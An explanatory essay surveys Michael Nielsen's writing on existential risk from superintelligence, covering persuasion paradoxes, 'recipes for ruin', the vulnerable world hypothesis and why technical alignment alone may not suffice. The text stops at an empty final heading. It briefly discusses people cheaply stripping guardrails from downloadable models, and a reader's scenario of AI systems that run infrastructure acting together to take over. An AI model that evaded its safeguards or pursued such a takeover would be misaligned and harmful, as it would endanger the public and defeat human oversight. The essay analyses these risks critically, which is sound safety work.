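# Michael Nielsen on existential risk from superintelligence and "wise optimism"

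## Who Michael Nielsen is and why Nielsen thinks the risk is hard to argue about

Michael Nielsen is a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, a research organisation. Since 2023 he has written a series of essays and talks on the possibility that artificial superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, could end humanity. His central claim is that the danger comes from the power such machines would confer, whether people or the machines wield it, so keeping the machines obedient would not remove the danger.

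Nielsen said in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023) that nearly all of his work had been about speeding science up. With Isaac Chuang he wrote *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2000), the standard textbook of its field. He argued for open science in *Reinventing Discovery* (2011), and his online introduction *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015) has had, by his count, seven million users. By November 2023 he was wondering publicly whether accelerating science was a good idea.

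Nielsen also has close ties to AI. Chris Olah, who went on to help found Anthropic, and Greg Brockman, who went on to help found OpenAI, credit his neural networks book with helping to draw them into the field. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, then stopped working on neural networks and declined any further involvement. In *Which Future?* (2026), he writes that his reasons were "certainly not solely" existential risk, which he then thought was some way off. In 2018 he shared a house with the OpenAI researchers Alec Radford and John Schulman while Radford was inventing GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT.

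Four texts carry the argument:

- Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), from September of that year, takes the form of an imagined interview and introduces both the "persuasion paradoxes" discussed below and the idea of "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures for causing catastrophe.
- Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), from December, turns from the danger to the response, which he calls "coceleration": developing capability and safety together.
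- Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), a talk from April, puts his criticism of AI alignment research at the centre, and a postscript added in June answers objections to it.
- *Which Future?*, the text of a talk from early 2026, works through AI models that design viruses and proteins, and recasts alignment as a problem for a whole civilisation.

### The terms

Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can rapidly learn to far outperform an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks, however it is built. The definition covers only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans aren't already close to the best possible performance. Poetry is therefore a grey area, and noughts and crosses is excluded. His example of this ability in a single domain is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go better than any human.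 Nielsen is impatient with people who answer a claim about ASI by listing what language models can't do, which he likens to refuting a claim about rockets by describing bicycles.

Existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. Nielsen's usage varies. In the 2024 essay, Nielsen uses the term for a threat that could plausibly kill every human being. In the 2025 talk, Nielsen also includes catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions or billions, because the analysis overlaps and one can lead to the other through war or failing infrastructure. That is a fair reason to discuss them together, but doing so makes the case look stronger than it is in places. It is much easier to argue plausibly that a pathogen could kill half of humanity than that one could kill everybody, and an argument for the first does not establish the second.

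Technical alignment is work on an AI system itself to make it do what its users intend, and to stop it from doing things society considers unsafe even when a user asks for them. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those rated highly. The researcher Paul Christiano developed RLHF from the mid-2010s, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to be sold as a product. Nielsen thinks this commercial use is part of the problem because it speeds up AI development.

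### Why Nielsen won't give a probability of doom

People who worry about ASI are often asked for their "probability of doom", a single number for the chance of catastrophe, and many now give one. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Wennerberg (2026) quotes two more estimates in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, sees perhaps a 20% chance that AI misalignment makes normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

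Nielsen calls the concept of p(doom) "badly misleading" because a single number hides how much the outcome depends on what people choose to do. They could make doom close to inevitable within decades, with or without ASI, or make it extremely unlikely. He became annoyed at hearing people at AI companies quote their number as though it were a weather forecast, when their own decisions affect the outcome. He grants that the number works as marketing, since a high or low one from someone respected makes others stop and ask why, but he thinks a concept that is good for marketing and bad for understanding will eventually lead people into mistakes.

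He is right about the habit, but he takes the objection too far. The chance of a car crash depends on what drivers choose, yet insurers still find it useful to estimate. Someone with little influence over AI companies who is deciding where to work or how to vote needs some view of what those companies will probably do. A forecaster can also state the condition, giving one figure for carrying on as now and another for a slowdown. And a number doesn't have to make people fatalistic. Irving's 50% appears in an article meant to alarm people. Christiano gave no figure in September 2026 when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Leaving out the figure does not seem to have made his warning any clearer.

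Nielsen has the same complaint about timelines, but gives some anyway, with conditions. In 2023 he thought humanity would probably make ASI "within three decades, perhaps much sooner", barring a disaster or a major effort to slow down. In December 2024 his "weakly-held guess" was one to three decades, with a considerable chance of it arriving earlier or later than that. Wennerberg reports that by November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an AI that could match a laboratory's own researchers during 2027. A year earlier, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Karger, Murphy and colleagues, found that a broader panel of experts was more cautious, with most forecasts falling far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

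### The persuasion paradoxes

When Nielsen began reading seriously about ASI, he thought the arguments on both sides were weak because the people making them had done poor work. He later decided they were weak because the problem is unusually hard to argue about, and he names three obstacles.

**A convincing account of the danger may itself be dangerous.** The most direct way to show that something could end humanity is to describe, step by step, how it would happen, but a complete description would also serve as instructions. Nielsen's example is the antimatter bomb. Few people are persuaded by "An ASI might find a cheap way for anyone to make one", but a working recipe that convinced everyone would be a catastrophe. So careful people stay vague, and critics dismiss them for it. Nielsen quotes an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never explain in convincing detail how things go wrong,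 and says he understands the frustration but wants the vagueness preserved. The talk behind *Which Future?* had a section on particular viruses that might cause pandemics, which Nielsen cut from the published text although everything in it was already public.

This obstacle is real, but it applies mainly to publication. Nielsen himself recounts that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt specific claims about which materials would undergo fission and why an explosion would follow. Governments have had ways of handling such material in confidence ever since. Scientists have also persuaded specialists in public without supplying a protocol. In 2024 a group of them explained in the journal *Science* why mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might evade immune defences and spread unchecked. Some of these scientists had been working towards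 such organisms and gave it up.

**A strong enough argument for a risk leads people to prevent it.** Nielsen imagines that around 1940 someone had published a truly convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would have been much less likely to build them, and the prediction would never have been tested. Climate change is a real but milder example. Fear of warming has helped drive the growth of renewable energy, which Nielsen put at about 15% a year, compared with a few per cent at most for fossil fuels.

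Strictly, this is a difficulty for prediction, not for argument. A doctor who tells a smoker "if you carry on, this will probably kill you" can be right and have good evidence, and the smoker who then quits does not prove the doctor wrong. But a warning that prevents a disaster looks like a false alarm from a distance, so it hurts the track record of whoever gave it.

The paradox also assumes that the people an argument persuades can act on it. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but development continued. A researcher who is persuaded and resigns can expect the company to hire a replacement, so an argument may persuade a profession without changing the outcome much.

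**If people can describe a pathway to catastrophe, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence.** Of the obstacles to arguing about the risk, this is the most particular to ASI, and in the 2024 essay Nielsen calls it the most serious. Novelists face a similar problem when they try to write characters much cleverer than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "an opaque wall across the future". In the 2025 talk, Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an ASI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Because anyone can follow this scenario, a sceptic can reply that it is an ordinary biosecurity problem, which a determined person could pursue through the scientific literature without any ASI. But if the claim is instead that an ASI would do something nobody has thought of, the sceptic has nothing to examine.

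We can get around part of this difficulty by arguing about outcomes without knowing how they would come about. A chess player, for example, can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without foreseeing a single move. We can also describe methods that people understand but cannot yet carry out. Nielsen does this in his reply to the sceptic about the virus, where he argues that the ASI matters because it would supply the competence that such cults have lacked. Some limits on an ASI are also predictable. It would still have to obey the laws of physics, and it probably could not solve every hard computational problem quickly.

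Nielsen acknowledges that all three obstacles would remain even if the worry about ASI were "total baloney". They also make the sceptics' case harder to argue. "You have no concrete scenario" is usually a good objection, but it is much weaker when people have a reason to keep scenarios private. Proving that no pathway exists would mean ruling out discoveries nobody has made. In 2023 Nielsen said he could find no work arguing that the risks are ordinary and manageable in anything like the depth of the best books on the other side, and he hoped somebody would write one.

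Someone who believes in an imaginary danger could recite the same three paradoxes word for word, a drawback of this even-handedness that Nielsen does not dwell on. The paradoxes can explain why evidence is missing, but they cannot replace it. Suppose there would be a 90% chance of seeing no detailed public account of a pathway to extinction if one existed, and a 100% chance if none did. Then the lack of an account multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9, which is very weak evidence against the danger. No assumptions of this sort would make it evidence in favour. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Nielsen complains that some sceptics will in effect accept nothing short of a usable plan to destroy the world. He has a point about those sceptics, but other people are asking for more modest evidence, much of which is safe to provide, such as how easily users can strip the safety limits from a model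 or how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

### Trained intuitions and toy models

In 2023 Nielsen said that "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest", rather than arguments, decide what people believe about the risk. He contrasted this with time dilation, the finding in relativity that moving clocks run slow. It contradicts common sense, but physicists accepted it quickly because the evidence was compelling. In a 2025 talk he called self-interest "too glib" an explanation, because many of the worried had passed up fortunes and the sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. He now attributed the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions, though later in the talk he said that money and status make the dismissive view easier to hold.

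Nielsen thinks the assumptions come from training. Experts spend thousands of hours acquiring what he calls "bundles of intuition", which differ between fields. Physicists and chemists have seen matter turn out to have astonishing powers, and many of them find it easy to believe that more dangerous ones remain to be discovered. Economists, he suspects, have little feeling for this, just as physicists often have a poor feeling for scarcity. This concession matters more than he allows, because whether a weapon would be cheap and whether institutions would respond in time are partly questions about scarcity and incentives, so the economist's training is as relevant as the physicist's. Neither group has had the feedback that normally makes an expert's intuition trustworthy.

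The difficulty seems to come from uncertainty as well as clashing intuitions. Karger and colleagues asked their panel for forecasts on many questions about AI. Roughly half the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The questions were mostly about AI's progress and effects rather than extinction, but the results suggest that many people in the field are unsure.

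Nielsen bases his hope for something better on a comparison with climate science. Around 1900, Svante Arrhenius calculated that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet, while Knut Angstrom held that the gas already absorbed nearly all the heat it could, so more would make little difference. Both were able scientists, but they relied on different toy models, or drastically simplified pictures, of the atmosphere. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and observation and better modelling produced the modern consensus in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen says "we're still at the toy model stage" on ASI.

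The comparison with climate science is a good one but not very comforting, because climate scientists had an atmosphere to measure and half a century to improve their models before the consequences became severe. Nielsen adds that an ASI might do something decisive that no model built beforehand would include. He describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who finds it extremely unlikely that cheap and catastrophic technologies are possible. Nielsen finds it likely, and neither could prove their view. He thinks the obvious way to find out is for ASI to arrive, and he hopes he turns out to be wrong.

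## The argument that deeper understanding could make catastrophe cheap

In the 2024 essay, Nielsen assumes that cheap, catastrophic technologies are probably possible and that ASI would bring them closer. He offers this as an intuition, and says that a full defence would mean conveying the whole culture of a science. The intuition has three parts that we can examine separately: deep understanding of nature gives people harmful abilities along with useful ones, some of the harmful abilities might be very cheap, and a superintelligence might find them long before people would.

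### Dual use

Knowledge is "dual use" when it can be used for both good and harm. Nielsen's main example is quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms. Much of modern medicine, materials science and computing grew out of it, but so did nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons.

Nielsen gives a more specific reason in the case of biology. Someone who wants to make a medical treatment safer has to learn what makes it more or less harmful, and somebody else can then use that knowledge to increase the harm. He concedes in a footnote that this reasoning doesn't fit nuclear weapons, because they depend on a sudden transition, the runaway chain reaction, rather than a gradual adjustment. For them he relies on the broader point that more fundamental knowledge has more applications, and nothing guarantees that they will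 all be good. He regards the balance of good and bad as an empirical question about our particular universe.

This is persuasive, but it doesn't show that deeper understanding could make catastrophe cheap. A century after physicists worked out quantum mechanics, billions of people own devices that depend on it, while fewer than ten states have nuclear weapons. The harmful use turned out to be far more expensive than the beneficial ones because the material for a bomb is very hard to produce. Nielsen must also claim that some use of deeper understanding would be both enormously harmful and cheap.

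### The question for the oracle

Nielsen puts that claim as a question to an all-knowing oracle. Is there a simple recipe that a bright teenager could follow, with $10,000 and a month's work and without arousing suspicion, to build a device that destroys the world? That would be an extreme case. The 2024 essay defines a recipe for ruin more broadly, as one that would let an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity, and nobody knows of one today.

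The oracle's answer depends on what is physically possible and what people can buy, so it would be the same if AI research had never begun. Nielsen uses an oracle because sceptics often complain, reasonably, that people worried about ASI credit it with godlike powers. The oracle lets us ask whether a recipe for catastrophe exists before we ask whether any machine could find it.

The history of nuclear weapons is some reason not to answer "no" too quickly. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need kilograms of scarce material. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and could hardly have confiscated such common materials. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons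 turned out to be harder to make.

A process that spreads by itself takes very little energy to start, so it could destroy a world without the huge amount of energy that many people feel this must take, and that no teenager could gather. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, Ice-9 is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9. Once a crystal reaches the sea, all the oceans freeze. The crystal supplies almost no energy and only sets off a rearrangement of the water into another form with similar energy.

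The usual rebuttal is that if Ice-9 were possible, it would already exist, because water molecules have jostled in the oceans for billions of years and would have formed a seed crystal by chance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) answers that the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so chance has produced only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous arrangement directly. Nielsen doesn't think Ice-9 itself is likely, but his point is about design in general.

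The reply works only for structures too complicated to arise by accident. Simple ones have had plenty of time to arise naturally, so the age of the Earth rules out many candidates. A recipe for ruin would have to be easy to follow yet produce something that almost never arises by chance. Fewer recipes meet both conditions than the oracle question suggests, though people routinely follow such recipes when they assemble ordinary electronics from parts they could never have made.

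Something a little like Ice-9 has happened on Earth. About 2.4 billion years ago, the atmosphere held only traces of oxygen. Then some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the life then on Earth. This is only a partial precedent, because the change was much slower than Vonnegut's freeze, life as a whole survived, and our ancestors came to depend on the oxygen. But it shows that something microscopic that copies itself can transform a planet using only sunlight and common materials.

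Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide and keep burning, so one intense spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but if they confirm the idea, the planet would seem safe to its inhabitants until one of them learned enough chemistry. Physics may therefore allow such worlds, though the example doesn't show that we live on one.

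Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on what defences people already have. A disease that devastates one population may not harm another that is immune, and a weapon matters less if the defence against it came first. Nielsen singles out "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever other technologies people had. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of a tiny self-copying machine or organism that spreads everywhere. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be not to develop the science that leads to it.

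### How vulnerable the world is

Nielsen often treats the existence of a recipe for ruin as the same thing as Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, but Bostrom's claim is broader. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. "By default" means as long as policing and global governance remain weak and human motives remain as varied as they are, with a few people who would destroy civilisation at any cost to themselves.

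The black ball need not be cheap. It could be a weapon that gives whoever strikes first such an advantage that rival superpowers feel driven to use it. It could also be something like a much worse version of global warming, where millions of people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also fairly low. The death of 15% of the world's population would count, as would a fall in world output of more than half that lasted over a decade. In the 2025 talk, Nielsen asks about a cheap technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. He acknowledges in the postscript that his version is more extreme, though he describes Bostrom's as being about a technology that "inevitably ends humanity", which is stronger than what Bostrom wrote.

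This difference affects what counts as evidence. The Cold War, when the superpowers built up some 70,000 nuclear warheads, is a good reason to take Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, but it is much weaker support for Nielsen's, because those warheads took the resources of superpowers. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

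By 2026 Nielsen had decided that we should ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than "true or false?" In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten to, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, bioengineering puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups for much less money. His new question is better because a weapon that took $10 million and twenty specialists would not be a recipe for ruin, but would be far more worrying than one that took a superpower. Researchers can also track how the cost and skill required change over time.

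### Four hopes

If recipes for ruin are a live possibility, then in Nielsen's account our safety rests on four hopes:

- No such recipe exists.
- If one exists, an ASI can't find it.
- If an ASI finds it, the guardrails on the system stop people from learning it.
- If people learn it anyway, nobody is both willing and able to use it.

Nielsen has strong doubts about all four hopes. But any one of them would be enough if it held completely, which helps the optimist more than he acknowledges. If each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail only one time in sixteen, though even that would be an appalling risk. The figure should be somewhat higher because the failures would tend to occur together, since a more capable AI would be better both at finding a recipe and at helping an unskilled person carry it out.

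The hope that nobody would use a recipe weakens quickly as more people get hold of it. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Nielsen's, that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying to use it. If 1,000 people have access, the chance of an attempt is about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If 10 million people have access, we should expect ten attempts a year, even though people are no more malicious. Even if only one in a hundred attempts succeeded, the chance of catastrophe would be almost 10% each year and better than even within a decade.

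Nobody knows the real rate. Bostrom argues that it can't be zero, given how many people act from hatred, revenge, delusion, or a wish to see what would happen. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, included trained scientists, and its leaders worked on chemical and biological weapons to bring about an apocalypse. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they wanted. The calculation assumes that everyone with access is an average person. Laboratories vet their staff, which should lower the rate, but people who went searching for a recipe would presumably be more dangerous than average.

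### What would slow an ASI down

Whether an ASI could find a recipe depends on what makes discovery hard. Nielsen describes three barriers. The intellectual barrier is that some problems are very difficult to think through, even for an ASI. Mathematical proofs, for instance, can be easy to check but extremely hard to find. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. Physicists could not have found the Higgs boson without an enormous particle accelerator, however clever they were.

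The experimental barrier exists because some facts depend on history. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might work out that DNA was possible, but would still have to look at living things to learn that they use it. Much of medicine, psychology and climate science also depends on facts of this kind. Nielsen thinks some people worried about ASI have been naive to suppose that a machine could solve all of science just by thinking.

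Nielsen therefore predicts that ASI will do best where accurate theories already exist. People have sometimes made advances by working mainly from theory. Physicists designed the first hydrogen bombs largely through theory and simulation, and researchers discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate in secret, by thinking about computation. Nielsen expects ASI to find many more phenomena hidden in existing theories.

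Events in 2026 fit the prediction well, as the intellectual barrier fell for exactly the kind of problem Nielsen had used to illustrate it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

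Mathematics is the most favourable case, though, because it needs no laboratory. Deducing new physical phenomena from known laws is harder to judge. Nielsen's own example involves the same equations. In 2023 he knew of nobody who had derived Navier–Stokes from quantum mechanics. OpenAI's result was about the equations themselves, which people had written down long before.

In the laboratory sciences, experiments are still the bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, and the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that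 reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Researchers at AI companies led both the survey and the ChatGPT study, but those companies have little reason to exaggerate the bottleneck.

A backlog like this would also slow someone searching for a recipe for ruin, but perhaps less than it would slow a drug company. The company has to show that a medicine works and is safe, often through years of trials, and a person who wants to cause harm can skip nearly all of that. Nielsen adds that robots could gather data much faster than people do, which would shrink the backlog for everyone.

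### What AI has done for novices in biology

The evidence on whether AI already lowers the skill needed for dangerous work is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns a beginner into a competent biologist, and it suggests that hands-on skill is a separate barrier. However, a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

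*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that are not novel. A company can make such a decision as a precaution, so it doesn't contradict the trial. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would provide better evidence than either the original trial or Anthropic's decision.

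Both pieces of evidence help us judge Nielsen's claim that destruction is getting cheaper. But they concern known dangers, and a recipe for ruin would be something new and worse, so we can infer almost nothing from them about how the oracle would answer.

### Fire, institutions and hostile machines

Nielsen uses fire to answer a feeling shared by many people who reject the argument, that great damage must take great effort. One person can start a fire for free and cause deaths and billions of dollars in damage. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it, together about 1.9% of its economy. Damage is therefore not always proportional to effort. But people still live tolerably well with fire, spending about five dollars on protection for every dollar lost. Nielsen replies that these defences took millennia to develop, and that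 something a few orders of magnitude worse might leave us no time.

A reader commenting on Nielsen's 2025 talk argued that, apart from biotechnology and nanotechnology, no plausible physical technology could be a recipe for ruin unless we are deeply wrong about physics. That may be true, but those two exceptions are large, and a single undefended field would be enough for Nielsen's argument.

Nielsen thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that institutions will adapt, as they usually have. Governments dealt with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol, and he points out that for every asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people largely overcame. He adds that someone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have predicted ruin without foreseeing the rule of law. He expects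 that fixing problems as they appear will still work in the short term, but doubts it can keep up if ASI greatly speeds up discovery.

His doubt is reasonable, but it depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities arrive. If they arrive in stages, smaller disasters will come first and give governments warning and a reason to act. But if the first clear sign of a recipe for ruin is somebody using it, past success at learning from mistakes won't help. The need for experiments makes gradual change more likely in biology than in purely theoretical fields.

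Another reader of the talk objected that a hostile AI wouldn't need special technology to kill us. If AI systems came to run our robots and infrastructure, they could act together to cut off the things people need to live. Nielsen replied, in the talk's postscript and again in 2026, that ASI itself counts as a kind of recipe for ruin. This stretches the term, since he admits that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, though he expects cheap ones to follow. It would be simpler to accept that there are two routes to catastrophe. Even if the oracle would say no, which would rule out cheap weapons, AI systems that already run the power stations could still take over.

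## Why Nielsen thinks aligning AI systems is not enough

Nielsen makes two claims about technical alignment, which his critics often confuse. He thinks alignment could not protect us by itself, even if it worked perfectly on the systems researchers apply it to. He also thinks much of the alignment work so far has made catastrophe more likely. His case for the first claim is much stronger.

### Obedience and guardrails

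In the 2024 essay, Nielsen imagines Vladimir Putin or a doomsday cult operating an ASI that does exactly what they want. The system would be working as its designers intended but could still do humanity enormous damage.

That deals only with obedience, which is half of technical alignment. The other half is guardrails, which make a system refuse some requests. An ASI with good guardrails would refuse to help the cult, so Nielsen also has to show that people could still get dangerous help even if the best-behaved systems had guardrails.

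One reason is that people disagree about what limits AI systems should have. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that won't discuss weapons, and some open source developers object to limits on principle. Even companies selling to the public differ. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok has guardrails, but Nielsen suggests that Musk tuned them for customers who think of themselves as edgier. In the 2025 talk, Nielsen adds that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal that developers can check against the world, but building an "aligned" system means adding complicated guardrails that depend on a shifting social consensus. A developer who wants an unrestricted system can skip that harder work.

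Nielsen also pointed out in 2023 that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, and ideas spread, so whoever builds a safe ASI shows others how to build an unsafe one. Governments can limit nuclear weapons partly because bomb material is scarce, but AI has no equally lasting bottleneck. GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, took a large team and a lot of money to build, and within a few years small open source groups were getting better results on modest budgets.

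Nielsen expected cheaper computing to carry this further, until systems that take massive resources to build today cost almost nothing. A company can keep the guardrails on a cheap model that it runs on its own computers, but cheaper computing also helps anyone who wants to run a model without guardrails.

People have cheaply removed the guardrails from models that developers released for download. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that even an effective safeguard for openly released biological models might not last.

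Nielsen concludes that alignment would have to succeed for every ASI that anyone ever builds. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty developers each have a 95% chance of keeping their guardrails intact. If those chances are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is only about 36%. Relying on guardrails alone is therefore a poor plan, even though one failure would not necessarily be fatal. A catastrophe would also require a recipe for ruin that can be found and someone willing to use it.

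### Matches and fire

Nielsen argues that whether a system is safe depends on its environment. We protect cities from fire by changing the buildings, with fire codes, better materials and alarms, rather than by designing matches that won't burn houses down. He thinks an ASI could likewise be safe only in a world that had prepared for it, and that if some recipes for ruin are bad enough, an ASI may not be safe in any world.

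The safety match, which lights only against a special surface, prevents accidental fires but not arson. Nielsen expects roughly the same of alignment. The comparison slightly understates what AI systems can do, because an AI system, unlike a match, can notice a suspicious request and refuse it or alert somebody. Guardrails can therefore stop some deliberate harm, provided the person intending it can't easily get a system without them.

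### Could an aligned superintelligence protect us?

When Nielsen's 2025 talk appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposed giving an ASI the principle that it shouldn't develop technologies human institutions can't keep up with. The reader argued that people often see dangers coming. Physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists are warning about mirror life before anyone has made it. The reader thought an ASI should be even better at foreseeing dangers.

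A principle like that might well keep a helpful ASI from discovering a recipe for ruin by accident, though even very able people have failed to foresee dangers. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test, expected six megatons and got fifteen. They had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. Nielsen uses the case to show how dangerous possibilities in nature can go unnoticed. An ASI might have caught that mistake. But a cautious ASI would restrain only itself, and one with a less careful owner would carry on with the research.

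The cautious ASI would therefore have to stop the others. Another reader accepted this and argued that the kind of defences Nielsen prefers would protect us only temporarily, whereas an aligned ASI could be far more reliable than any human institution and protect us permanently. A third replied that such a system would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist, so in practice we would get an ASI loyal to one government or company. Nielsen's view is close to the third reader's. He expects several parties to build ASIs that work against each other, unless one organisation achieves "totalitarian dominance".

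The disagreement is largely about whether one trustworthy system could get ahead and stay ahead. If it could, alignment would be most of the problem. But if many groups reach ASI within a few years of each other, as falling costs suggest, Nielsen is right that aligning some of the systems won't be enough. The complaint about "only buying time" is also weak, because researchers on every side say they need more time.

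Another reader agreed with Nielsen that whether we can control ASI doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, but wrote that it does affect what we should do. If control is possible, companies and countries should coordinate how they develop ASI. If it isn't, they should consider a pause, or prepare to live alongside systems that nobody directs. Nielsen had said that control is fundamental to neither question, but the reader has the stronger argument about what we should do.

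### Safety that companies will pay for

Nielsen's harsher claim is that alignment work has done harm, and his argument starts with who pays for that work. He calls safety "market-supplied" when providing it serves a company's commercial interests in the short to medium term. For example, a company whose toasters electrocute people will lose its customers, so it makes safe toasters even if it doesn't care about humanity. Non-market safety is safety that no company has such a commercial reason to provide.

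His example of markets working is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. It entered service in 1952, and within two years three had broken up in flight. Nielsen originally blamed cracks at the corners of its square windows, but he corrected this in March 2026 after Soren Bjornstad told him it was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report. De Havilland did strengthen the cabin and windows against metal fatigue, which still supports his broader point that crashes are terrible for business and manufacturers learn from them. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fifty-fold in fifty years. But the improvement didn't come from the market alone, since a government laboratory traced the Comet's fatigue problem and the British authorities grounded the aircraft.

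Markets deal less well with harm that takes decades to show, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or that falls on people other than the customer, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects both problems with ASI, because its dangers will stay hidden inside the models for a long time and will come from collective progress for which no single company is responsible. He doubts that a company that takes credit for new drugs will take responsibility when somebody else uses its methods to design something lethal.

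### From Tay to ChatGPT

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it quickly learned from users to produce racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen says this failure gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop ways of suppressing such behaviour. RLHF then made ChatGPT acceptable to the public, the press and governments. It became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and investors put large sums into a race to build something better. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be getting brief mentions on page 19 of *The New York Times*.

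Nielsen compares alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so without such mechanisms there would be no nuclear threat. By 2026 he saw a feedback loop in which alignment researchers make AI systems easier to adopt, adoption brings in money, and AI companies use that money to train and hire more alignment researchers.

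Tay can't be the reason Christiano began working on RLHF, though it may explain why companies wanted it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) dates his first post on the approach to 2015, before Tay existed, and says he pursued it as a step towards solving harder alignment problems. This complicates Nielsen's advice that people should work on non-market safety, because RLHF looked like non-market safety when Christiano started on it, and researchers can't always tell which of their ideas will later help to sell a product.

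### How Nielsen's position hardened

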